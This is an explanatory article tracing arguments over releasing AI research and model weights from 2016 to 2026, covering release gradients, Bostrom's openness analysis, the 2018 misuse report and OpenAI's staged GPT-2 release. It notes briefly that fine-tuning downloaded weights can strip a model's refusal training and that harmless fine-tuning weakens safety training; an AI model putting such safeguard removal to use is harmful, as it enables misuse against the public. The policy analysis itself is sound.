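# How arguments about releasing AI research and models changed from 2016 to 2026: publication norms, structured access and marginal risk

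## What can be released, and who has argued about it

Anyone who builds an AI system has to decide how much of it others may see, use and copy. Developers can publish everything, from the research paper to the finished model, or keep the system's existence secret, but most choose something in between. Researchers, companies and governments have argued about this choice since about 2016. People who favour openness say it lets outsiders check developers' claims, gives poorer countries and smaller firms a share in the technology, and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. People who favour restraint say that criminals and hostile governments can also download what is released, and that a developer cannot take back a powerful model once others have copies.

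In 2016 people worried mostly about releasing research and source code. Krakovna (2016) wrote *Clopen AI* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. The essay listed research papers, data and source code as the technical information a developer might share. She thought code was the most dangerous part, because other people would struggle to rebuild a working system from a paper when so much depends on settings that are hard to get right. She proposed judging each part separately. A developer might, for example, publish the code that sets a system's objective but hold back the code that makes the system good at reaching it.

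Her list did not name the trained model, which is the subject of most of the dispute today. Cost probably explains much of the change. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, the leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Someone who has the trained model avoids most of that expense, which someone with only the code would still have to pay.

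### The parts of an AI project

Rivals learn where to look even from an announcement that something works. The Partnership on AI, a membership body of companies, academics and civil-society groups, warned in its guidance for researchers that such an announcement could in some cases be dangerous. A paper also explains the method, so a skilled team with its own data and computers can try to repeat it. Code saves that team much of the engineering, though how much depends on the code. The Partnership on AI saw far less potential for misuse in training code for a single GPU (the kind of chip most developers use to train models) than in code that spreads the work over hundreds of them. A recipient of the training data can use it to train a rival model, but can also check it for bias and private information. A developer that only wants others to be able to check its results can release a small sample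 of the data.

A trained model consists of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone who has the weights, a program to run them and a powerful enough computer can use the model without asking permission. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can add an ability, such as fluency in a minority language or skill at writing up medical notes. It can also remove a restriction, such as the model's trained tendency to refuse to help with crimes.

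A developer can also let people use a model without releasing its weights. The simplest way is through a chatbot on a website. With an API (application programming interface), a customer's program sends a request over the internet to the provider's computers, which run the model and send back the answer. Some providers also sell fine-tuning this way and keep the altered model on their own computers.

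*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release options on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open. The table below follows a similar scale from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but its last example comes from Solaiman.

| Level of access | What a user can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly; the developer keeps the model in-house | Flamingo (Google) |
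| Hosted | Use the model through a particular app or website | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| API | Send requests from other software and build products on the answers | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the provider's terms | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study how the developer trained the model, within the limits of a licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
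| Fully open | Use, study and alter all the parts freely | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

Solaiman's scale includes a level for staged release, in which a developer publishes versions of a model in steps and watches for harm in between. This level fits awkwardly with the others because it describes timing, and a model that starts there later moves to another level. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-2 in stages until the full model was available to download.

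Solaiman also placed prominent systems from 2018 to 2022 on the scale. Developers usually released systems openly until GPT-2, after which they increasingly closed or limited their language models. Models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to stay open, while large companies kept their more powerful ones closed. She did not claim that her sample was complete. The pattern has since weakened, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

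### Why nobody can recall weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor requests, refuse some of them, and limit how fast a customer can send them. It can also close an account, fix a fault for every user at once, or switch the model off. It can do none of this to a copy that someone else has downloaded. GitHub and Hugging Face, the websites where developers post code and models, can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can still get a copy from someone who downloaded it earlier. If the developer publishes a corrected version, people can keep using the old one.

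Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot undo the release. A developer who waits keeps both options, which is a good reason to test a model thoroughly first. It doesn't settle whether to release the model, since people who would have used it lose out while the developer waits.

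The distinction between releasing weights and offering a service is less clear in practice. Someone who has the weights may still be unable to use them, because the largest models need far more computing power than an ordinary person owns. Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger of deliberate misuse of frontier models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. An API can also reveal more than its owner intends. Solaiman reports that EleutherAI, a research collective, used its testing software to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API alone.

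Some developers have compromised by giving weights only to approved people or by delaying their release. Solaiman considered such restrictions a real but unreliable barrier, since researchers share things with each other and a developer cannot monitor them all. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

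### Open weights and open source

Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source". "Open-weight" is more accurate for most of these models, because anyone can download the weights but the developer has not published the training data or training code.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written a separate definition for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, without asking permission. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and what the definition calls "data information". Under this last requirement, the developer must describe all the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but need not hand over data that it has no right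 to share. Meta's Llama models do not meet the definition, because Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions and publishes the code for running the models but not for training them.

How much the distinction matters depends on the argument. Scientists who want to reproduce a model from scratch, or find out why it behaves as it does, need the data and code as well as the weights, but someone who wants to strip out its safeguards needs only the weights. For that reason, Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defines open models as those with widely available weights, while acknowledging that release is a matter of degree. Earlier papers often use "open source" to mean only that the weights are public.

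### Misuse, accidents and racing

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) distinguish misuse risk from accident risk, a useful distinction for sorting claims about release. Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, as with automated fraud or a forged video in an election campaign. Accident risk is the possibility that an AI system causes harm by behaving in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road.

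Their main point was that these two categories leave out structural risk, which arises because technology also changes the situation in which people make decisions. Competition can push careful, well-meaning people into taking risks, and racing between AI developers is the case that matters most for publication. Their example was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although the crash had first looked like a failure of its vision system. They also found that engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that a jumpy car would compare badly with competitors' cars and were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

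A single release can affect all of these risks. Open weights make misuse easier because a malicious user can remove the safeguards and nobody sees how the model is then used. They can also make accidents more likely. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training, and they note that a flaw in one popular model spreads to every product that other firms build on it. Publication can also intensify a race between developers, since rivals can copy what they read. Restraint by one developer may not help much here. The Partnership on AI gave the example of an organisation that delays a release to work on safeguards while a competitor uses the delay to launch a similar system without any.

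Most of the argument since 2019 has been about misuse. Tse and colleagues cover misuse and accidents but leave out systemic risks and loss of control (AI systems acting beyond human control), because they found no substantial evidence that open weights make these risks worse than closed models do. They based this judgment on the evidence in 2026 and say they will revise it if the evidence changes.

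### The organisations and the people

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford supplied many of the early ideas. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study threats to humanity's long-term future. Its interests included "information hazards", harms that come from spreading true information. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*, it blamed growing administrative trouble with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020.

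The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside FHI. According to GovAI, the political scientist Allan Dafoe founded it in 2018 as the successor to two smaller groups at Oxford and Yale. It has been an independent non-profit since 2021.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started in late 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory publicly committed to openness. Krakovna listed its launch announcement among the things that had prompted the discussion, and several of the releases disputed since then are OpenAI's. The Partnership on AI treated the question as one for the whole research community and ran a project on publication norms, or shared expectations about when and how to publish research that others could misuse. Later, researchers including Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang at Stanford and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton led the work on marginal risk, the risk that a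 release adds to what already exists.

A few people carried ideas from Oxford into companies and governments. Miles Brundage was at FHI when he led *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report whose 26 authors included Dafoe and OpenAI's Jack Clark. Brundage joined OpenAI the same year and worked on policy there until 2024, including when it released GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2026 he launched an institute that campaigns for outside audits of the leading AI companies (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026).

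GovAI left Oxford because Dafoe went to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, the announcement of the split, explains that the university would not let him hold both posts and that GovAI's status at Oxford depended on his status there. It names Toby Shevlane, who wrote with Dafoe on the effects of publishing AI research, among the FHI staff likely to help with the new organisation. A reader objected in a comment under the announcement that a group co-led by a DeepMind employee would have a conflict of interest in studying how to regulate AI companies. The reply was that people with a clear conflict would stay out of the relevant decision.

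GovAI's *Team* page shows where others have gone. Shevlane runs Mantic, an AI forecasting company. Jade Leung, who helped found GovAI, worked for OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Elizabeth Seger, a former GovAI research scholar who wrote on limits to open release, advises on policy at the Tony Blair Institute. The page also lists Brian Tse as an affiliate. Tse heads Concordia AI, the Chinese AI safety organisation that wrote the 2026 framework on open weights with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of such models.

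The 2024 marginal-risk paper had 25 authors from 16 organisations, none of them from this Oxford circle. So the two sides of the later argument about open weights developed largely separately and often started from different questions.

### Nine cases, 2016 to 2026

- 2016–2017: Bostrom's analysis of openness in AI development, which was in circulation by August 2016 and appeared in a journal the next year.
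- 2019: OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months.
- 2020: Shevlane and Dafoe's paper on whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders.
- 2021: the Partnership on AI's white paper on publication norms.
- 2020–2022: OpenAI's GPT-3 API, and Shevlane's proposal of structured access, under which people can use a model but cannot copy or alter it.
- 2023: the leak of the weights of Meta's LLaMA, and the case for limits on open weights.
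- 2024: the marginal-risk framework, published in February, and the US government's use of it.
- 2025: OpenAI's release of the open-weight gpt-oss models in August.
- 2026: the dispute over Chinese open-weight models.

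## Bostrom's 2017 analysis of openness in AI development

Soon after OpenAI's launch, Bostrom (2016) examined in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* whether the world would benefit if AI developers shared more of their work. FHI released the paper as a technical report, and *Global Policy* published the final version in May 2017. Bostrom knew of no earlier academic work on the question and called his conclusions tentative. He thought that more sharing was good for the time being, but that sharing research and code could become dangerous as AI approached human level.

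Bostrom usually used "openness" to mean that a developer promptly releases all its relevant source code and publishes freely on its algorithms and scientific insights. But he described it as "a vector with multiple dimensions", each a matter of degree. A developer can also share or withhold its data, its safety techniques, its goals, and what it knows about its systems' abilities. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were already fairly open, since their researchers regularly presented their latest work and sometimes released the code, but none was close to being as open as possible. He pointed out that a laboratory could even install webcams and microphones so that outsiders could follow its meetings.

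### The near term

Bostrom first asked whether openness speeds up AI development. Code and ideas cost almost nothing to copy, so sharing them spreads existing techniques quickly, but he expected the effect to be small because so much was already public. The long-term effect is less clear. Firms pay for research partly because they can profit from keeping the results to themselves, so a law or norm that made them all share could reduce their spending. They would still have some reasons to invest, because rivals need time to copy an idea, a company can give away software and sell support for it, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom thought a general rule could either speed up or slow progress, while a single laboratory that chose to share more would probably speed it up, especially in basic research.

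He guessed that faster progress was desirable. Self-driving vehicles, for instance, might eventually prevent many of the 1.2 million road deaths each year. He also listed harms, including cyberattacks, persecution of dissidents and new weapons for terrorists, but thought good effects in the same areas were at least as plausible. Better surveillance, for example, might suppress crime. A developer could withhold something like the code of an autonomous weapon, but basic research has too many uses for anyone to separate the harmful work from the beneficial.

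To Bostrom, nearly any increase in openness looked good in the near term. He acknowledged that this conclusion relies heavily on the past record of technology and economic growth, and he treated misuse as one of the ordinary harms that come with progress.

### Why a closer race is dangerous

Bostrom considered two long-term problems. The control problem is how to build AI that does what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people in charge of such AI to use it for the common good.

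Bostrom gave little weight to the possibility that openness would bring advanced AI sooner, because he expected only a modest change in the date. Whether an earlier date is good depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so anyone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want advanced AI soon. Someone who gives future generations equal weight will care more about avoiding existential catastrophe. Faster development leaves less time to solve the control problem, although reaching superintelligent AI sooner might prevent other catastrophes, such as nuclear war.

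Bostrom gave much more weight to how close the race would be. If all developers have the same algorithms, or even the same code, they differ only in computing power and data, and more of them can build systems close to the best. The leader might have a working system but need another six months to design, install and test the means of controlling it, because that work depends on the details of the finished system. A developer with a two-year lead could take the six months and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead would lose first place, possibly to a less careful rival. When many rivals are close behind, at least one is likely to go ahead without safeguards, and it is harder for all of them to agree to wait.

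In a close race, a developer is also at a disadvantage if it adopts any safety measure that makes its system perform worse. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead could accept the slower speed for a while and use the time to improve its methods or negotiate with others.

Both arguments assume that the leader would use its lead to work on safety. If it would instead use the time to extend its advantage, a closer race does much less harm. They also assume that some essential safety work can only be done late in development. If researchers could finish and publish that work in advance, any competitor could use it, and the leader would have less need to pause.

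### Many developers or one

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had argued that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. Greg Brockman, another founder, made a similar point in March 2016 in a draft reply to a *Wired* fact-checker, writing that if many agents had about the same capabilities, "they could keep any one bad actor in check". The draft appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' emails.

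Bostrom accepted that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI, but he doubted that a large number of AI systems would keep each other under control. If developers share code, their systems may have the same flaw and could fail together. He added that a balance among AI systems might do little for people, just as the existence of many competing humans did not much help other hominid species.

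He also worried that openness would make a "singleton" less likely, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, possibly a democratic one, that can solve global coordination problems. He thought the world might need one if some future technology favours attack over defence. His example was an engineered microbe that is cheap to make but extremely expensive to guard against. The more independent actors can make it, the more likely it is that one will eventually release it. This is the closest Bostrom comes to the later arguments about misuse, but he is concerned with how many powers the world contains after advanced AI arrives, and says little about criminals downloading a particular program.

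Sharing algorithms leaves the advantage with governments and rich companies if computing power is the bottleneck, but helps small groups if ideas are. Bostrom gave a simple model of why it helps them. Suppose an AI requires *k* key ideas and each researcher finds any given one at a rate of *r* per year. Someone working alone for *y* years finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. In the same time, a group of *n* researchers finds a given idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), so it is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to find them all.

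If each researcher finds a given idea at a rate of one in a hundred per year, then over ten years a group of ten is about 6.6 times as likely as a lone researcher to find one missing idea, but about 290 times as likely to find three. Closed development therefore greatly favours large groups, because each group has to find every idea itself. A newcomer may need to find only the last idea if everyone shares theirs.

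### What outsiders can contribute

The best argument that openness helps with the control problem is that it lets outsiders work on safety. But outsiders would also make the system more capable, so their help favours openness only if it advances safety more. Bostrom gave two reasons why it might. Developers soon find out when a system performs badly, but they get much less feedback about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about that. Outsiders may also care more about safety, since everyone shares its benefits while the profits from a better product go to its owner.

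He added that the second reason could reverse for an unusually altruistic group, because less conscientious outsiders might dilute its work. He warned in an endnote that most groups will believe they are unusually altruistic whether or not they are. The warning applies to any company that cites its own sense of responsibility as a reason for secrecy.

### The verdict on each form of openness

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's verdict | Main considerations |
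|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good now, probably harmful close to advanced AI | Spreads benefits early, but later tightens the race |
| Data | Much the same as science and code | Privacy is an extra problem, and many data sets serve only one application |
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good | Developers should avoid revealing too much else along with them |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Helps society prepare, but may intensify the race |
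| Values, goals and governance | Generally good | Builds trust and reduces pressure to cut corners |

In Krakovna's summary, developers should generally share strategic information, such as goals and forecasts, while technical information becomes riskier to share over time. She proposed that the leading companies draw up joint guidelines for both, although she thought outsiders would struggle to verify how much a company was sharing.

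Openness about capabilities fits her division least well. Bostrom cited a model he built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, in which developers take more risks when they know how far along their rivals are, even if they learn nothing about how the rivals' systems work. Governments would also find it easier to take over a project if they knew how advanced it was. Open science and code make a takeover harder, because they spread development over many places and countries.

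His verdict on open science and code depends on values as well as forecasts. He thought a closer race was easier to defend if one cares only about people alive today, because it raises the chance that each of them gets some share of an enormous future wealth. A small share might be nearly as good for one person as a large one.

### Opening first and closing later

If advanced AI is still far off, other people will probably learn or rediscover a laboratory's current findings before the race reaches its final stage. Bostrom therefore suggested that a project might start open, collect the early benefits, and close at the right time.

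The freedom to close later makes the plan attractive to a laboratory, but it also means that the laboratory can no longer use its openness as a promise. One of the main reasons to favour openness is the hope that it will stop anyone from monopolising AI. Competitors who trust that they will share in the benefits have less reason to rush, which also helps with safety. But if a laboratory can close whenever it likes, competitors can infer little from its current openness about what it will do once sharing puts it at a disadvantage.

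Bostrom noted a further objection, that if a laboratory can move from closed to open more easily than from open to closed, it may do better to start closed and keep both options.

### The 2018 proposals on misuse

Bostrom's earlier idea of information hazards covers two dangers of openness. In his argument about racing, published research can do harm by removing the leading developer's advantage, even if every reader means well. Krakovna used the term for the danger that people would misuse human-level AI if its developers open-sourced it.

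Brundage and colleagues took up misuse in their 2018 report, which grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. They considered only deliberate harm, using technology that already existed or might plausibly exist within five years. They excluded races to the bottom on safety, which they thought important but outside their scope, so they left out Bostrom's main concern and concentrated on what he had passed over quickly. They did not claim to have a solution. They offered several models of openness as subjects for research:

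- **Risk assessment before publication.** Researchers would ask what could happen if a particular capability became widely available, and then decide how much to publish. Computer-security researchers already do something similar when they show that an attack is possible but withhold a fully working version.
- **Central access licensing.** Customers would use a capability without receiving the code, much as they now do through an API, under terms that forbade malicious uses.
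- **Sharing among trusted organisations.** Groups that met security and ethical standards could exchange sensitive results. They might use an AI tool for hacking to find and fix weaknesses, for example.

The case for risk assessment is that the more a developer shares, the less skill and computing power someone else needs to reproduce the result, whether for legitimate work or for crime. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of software that imitates a particular person's voice, which would be useful both to fraudsters and to security researchers testing defences against them. They imagined institutions that would hold back a risky paper until safeguards were ready but still credit the researchers with the discovery.

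This partly answers Bostrom's point that nobody can sort basic research by its uses. Someone assessing voice imitation can consider a specific capability and some obvious crimes it could be used for, but the method would work less well for a new general-purpose learning algorithm.

Brundage and colleagues anticipated several weaknesses of central access, which later became the usual way to sell the most capable models. Customers might copy a model's behaviour by sending it many requests. Well-meaning researchers would lose access to its inner workings, and control over AI would become concentrated in a few organisations. Some people at the workshop considered this concentration the greatest threat from AI. Central access also works only while outsiders cannot build the same models themselves.

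They also warned companies not to use misuse as an excuse when their real motive was competition, and asked anyone who restricted publication to explain why publicly. Such explanations help only if outsiders can tell which of the stated reasons led to the decision.

### Did laboratories open first and close later?

OpenAI's founders had discussed this plan within weeks of launching. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded an email from a critic who thought their approach was dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, replied that as advanced AI got closer "it will make sense to start being less open". He accepted that open code could help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe system. He said the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, not that the company had to share its science. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for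 the moment "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published part of this exchange after Musk sued the company.

OpenAI then did much as Sutskever had proposed. In its 2018 Charter, it said it expected to publish less in future, and in 2019 it at first withheld the full GPT-2 model. By 2023 it was disclosing nothing about the training data of GPT-4, its leading model, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety in its technical report, according to Fortune (2023). When The Verge asked Sutskever that year why the policy had changed, he said "Flat out, we were wrong", according to *Incoming hot take on this Verge article*, a blog post quoting the interview. That answer is hard to reconcile with his email, in which he had described early openness as a temporary strategy.

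The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had also made it harder for its researchers to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher could not imagine the laboratory now releasing the transformer papers, which introduced the design behind modern language models, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

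Meta released its Llama models openly for years but kept Muse Spark proprietary in April 2026, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Four months later it released open models again, the Glimmer series, which it trained to learn from the larger Muse Spark (Fortune, 2026). After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we have been on the wrong side of history" on open source, though he added that not all his colleagues agreed (Fortune, 2025).

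Bostrom was right that laboratories would find it useful to open first and close later, though their reasons look more commercial than his. He wanted a leading project to close so that it could slow down when safety required it. OpenAI gave safety as one of its reasons, but the companies closed while competing hard with each other, and secrecy helped them compete.

Bostrom was also right about the promise of openness, since whatever OpenAI's founders promised did not keep the company open. Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of breaking a commitment to open-source its large language models, and the company replied that no formal founding agreement existed (SiliconANGLE (2026)). In May 2026 a jury rejected the suit because Musk had filed it too late, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken its word (Fortune (2026)).

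### Did openness tighten the race?

The transformer is the best evidence for Bostrom's claim. Google researchers published the design in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business. If Google had kept the design secret, OpenAI might have taken years longer to build ChatGPT, though other researchers could have found a similar design.

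Altman's reaction to DeepSeek gives weaker support. The Decoder reports that he expected OpenAI to keep building better models but to have "less of a lead" than before. This was a forecast from an interested party, and he did not separate the effect of DeepSeek's openness from that of its engineers' skill.

The companies that now compete most closely keep their best models closed, which is evidence against openness being the main cause of that close competition. Google's Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals in late 2025 and prompted OpenAI to declare its own code red, but by August 2026 Google had fallen behind again, according to Fortune (2026). Earlier shared research probably helped them all start from a similar place. Since then, money and the movement of staff may have kept them close. Bostrom named staff and interns as important carriers of ideas between companies.

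The best open-weight models are less than a year behind, so a leading developer that took Bostrom's six-month pause would use up more than half its lead over them. A closed rival would probably overtake it before they did. Openness can therefore tighten a race, but the laboratories' move away from openness has not restored the lead that Bostrom hoped would give a developer time to pause.

Computing power has also mattered more than some of those involved expected. Sutskever wrote in February 2016 that powerful ideas counted for more than massive computer clusters. OpenAI says that by early 2017 its founders had realised they would need computing power costing billions of dollars a year. Bostrom had left open whether hardware or ideas would be the bottleneck. If it is hardware, published research helps rich competitors most and lets few small groups catch up.

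Open weights change that calculation because anyone who downloads them avoids most of the cost of training. Bostrom, like Krakovna, did not consider the trained model separately.

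## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release most of it. OpenAI's founders had privately discussed becoming less open three years earlier. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in the text of eight million web pages, so it could continue almost any passage a user typed. On subjects common in that text, such as Brexit, it produced a reasonable passage about half the time. It also made mistakes, such as describing fires that burned under water.

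In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use models like GPT-2 to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", including fake news stories, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam. It published a paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. Shevlane later classed this as selective disclosure, which means publishing parts of a piece of research and withholding the rest.

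OpenAI had warned of such a step in its 2018 Charter, a statement of the company's principles. It expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Bostrom had recommended a similar approach, sharing safety research while publishing less of other work, to avoid a close race. OpenAI was more worried about misuse, the subject of the 2018 report led by Brundage, who helped decide how to release GPT-2.

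OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It wanted AI researchers to start discussing publication norms, as biologists and computer-security researchers already did, and promised to return to the subject in six months.

### Four releases in nine months

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Published at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
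| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes, and part of the training data |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | Technical report, and a model legal agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Detector for GPT-2's text, and a summary of the model's known problems |

OpenAI first used the term "staged release" in May. Its February announcement had mentioned no later stages, and MIT Technology Review described the May policy as a revision, though in November OpenAI wrote of its "original staged release plan". The May policy also let selected partners study the largest versions before their public release. The partners included Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International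 Studies.

When deciding what to release in May, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others would build something similar, what legitimate users wanted and what misuse it could find. It judged the 355-million-parameter model much less risky than the full model, and thought many groups could already train one as good as the smaller version.

By November other developers had released language models larger than GPT-2, so the last few weeks of OpenAI's delay kept little from anyone. OpenAI nevertheless kept to its schedule for publishing the full model because it wanted to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

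### What OpenAI and its partners found

OpenAI collected its findings in a technical report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, which a team under Irene Solaiman published in August and revised in November.

Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said the small gain from the last step made it more willing to release the full model. This reasoning is flawed because each release makes the next one easier to justify. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter version released in May, but 0.65 points of that gain were already present in the version released in August.

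In an earlier experiment, Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain found that 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out some of the articles first, as a propagandist probably would, so the result reflects what a person and the model can produce together. OpenAI said such findings made it more cautious about release. Neither experiment tested whether the articles changed anyone's opinions or whether a propagandist could get people to read them.

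The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and found that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology. They showed that extremist groups could use the model this way, but not whether any would prefer its output to their own writing.

OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. Most text online in 2019 came from people, so even a small error rate could produce many false positives. If 100 of every 10,000 posts were machine-written and the detector were right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would correctly flag 95 posts and wrongly flag 495, so people would have written about five in six of the flagged posts. OpenAI had said in August that a detector in everyday use would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%, and that fine-tuning a model made its text harder to detect. It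 recommended combining detectors with human judgement and with data about where a text came from.

OpenAI gave as one reason for publishing the full GPT-2 model that it would help defenders detect machine-generated text. Text from larger models was harder to recognise, but training a detector on it made the detector more accurate and robust. OpenAI accepted that publishing its detector would also help people evade detection.

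OpenAI found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, but it saw no cases of actual misuse and no sign that anyone had written code or instructions for it. It admitted that it could not know of every threat.

### Two students rebuild the model

OpenAI knew from the start that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It argued that withholding the model would initially limit who could do so and give people time to discuss the consequences. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced the model, none of which had published a full-size version.

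Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language models, published their own version of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, a paper they wrote with colleagues, explains that they gathered web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, much as OpenAI had done, and adapted the code of another model, Grover. The training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud-computing prices, but Google supplied the computing power free. On most of the standard tests their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's.

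They wanted to show that OpenAI's delay depended on GPT-2 being hard to replicate, and that it hardly was. They also thought large language models were the best available tools for detecting machine-written text, so publishing one would help defenders.

AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, concludes from the students' replication of GPT-2 that a skilled criminal with enough computing power could have done the same before defenders were ready. This seems right, though the students had help that a criminal might have lacked. The most valuable help was free computing from Google, but replication was also easy partly because other researchers had been open, since the students relied on OpenAI's paper and Grover's published code.

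The cost was predictable. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, published the day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated that training the model in a month would take 80 GPUs and about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Buying eight GPUs and training for ten months would cost about $20,000. Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months, and the first public one took six months.

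### Grover and CTRL

In the spring of 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model they had built to write fake news. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) interviewed its lead developer, Rowan Zellers, for *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. The researchers reasoned that malicious people would easily build their own model anyway, that defenders needed to study how such an attack might work, and that secrecy gave poor protection.

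Despite this reasoning, Grover's developers did not release everything at once. They published the code for building the model, but researchers initially had to email them for the larger versions' weights, which they made public several months later. OpenAI therefore counted the Grover team among those that had adopted a staged release like its own. The two teams disagreed less about timing than about whether to publish the means of building the model, and the Brown students used the code that the Grover team had published.

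Salesforce, a business software company, published its text generator CTRL in full immediately. The company's chief scientist, Richard Socher, had at first criticised OpenAI's delay, saying that such models were not dangerous. When he defended CTRL's release, he said that they were dangerous, but that this was a reason for more openness because researchers needed access to "expose and guard against potentially malicious use cases". He may have changed his mind about the danger, but an argument for release that applies whether or not a model is dangerous needs some evidence of what defenders will do with the model.

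There was some evidence that disclosure helped defenders. Grover's developers studied how to detect its output, and OpenAI's own detector was a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a Facebook language model. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), the data that Gokaslan and Cohen had collected for their copy of GPT-2 was instrumental in developing RoBERTa. The students' work therefore helped OpenAI build its detector. But the detector was too inaccurate to use alone. Shevlane and Dafoe also objected that the case for disclosure came from computer security, where publishing a flaw often leads to a quick and complete repair.

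### Publicity, futility and open science

Howard reported that most academic researchers on language processing reacted badly to the announcement. They said that GPT-2 was nothing special, mainly a larger version of an earlier model, and that OpenAI had withheld it to attract attention. He disagreed with the first complaint. He accepted that the method was not new, but said that every layperson he spoke to was stunned by the results, and that showing something is possible often matters more than solving the engineering problem.

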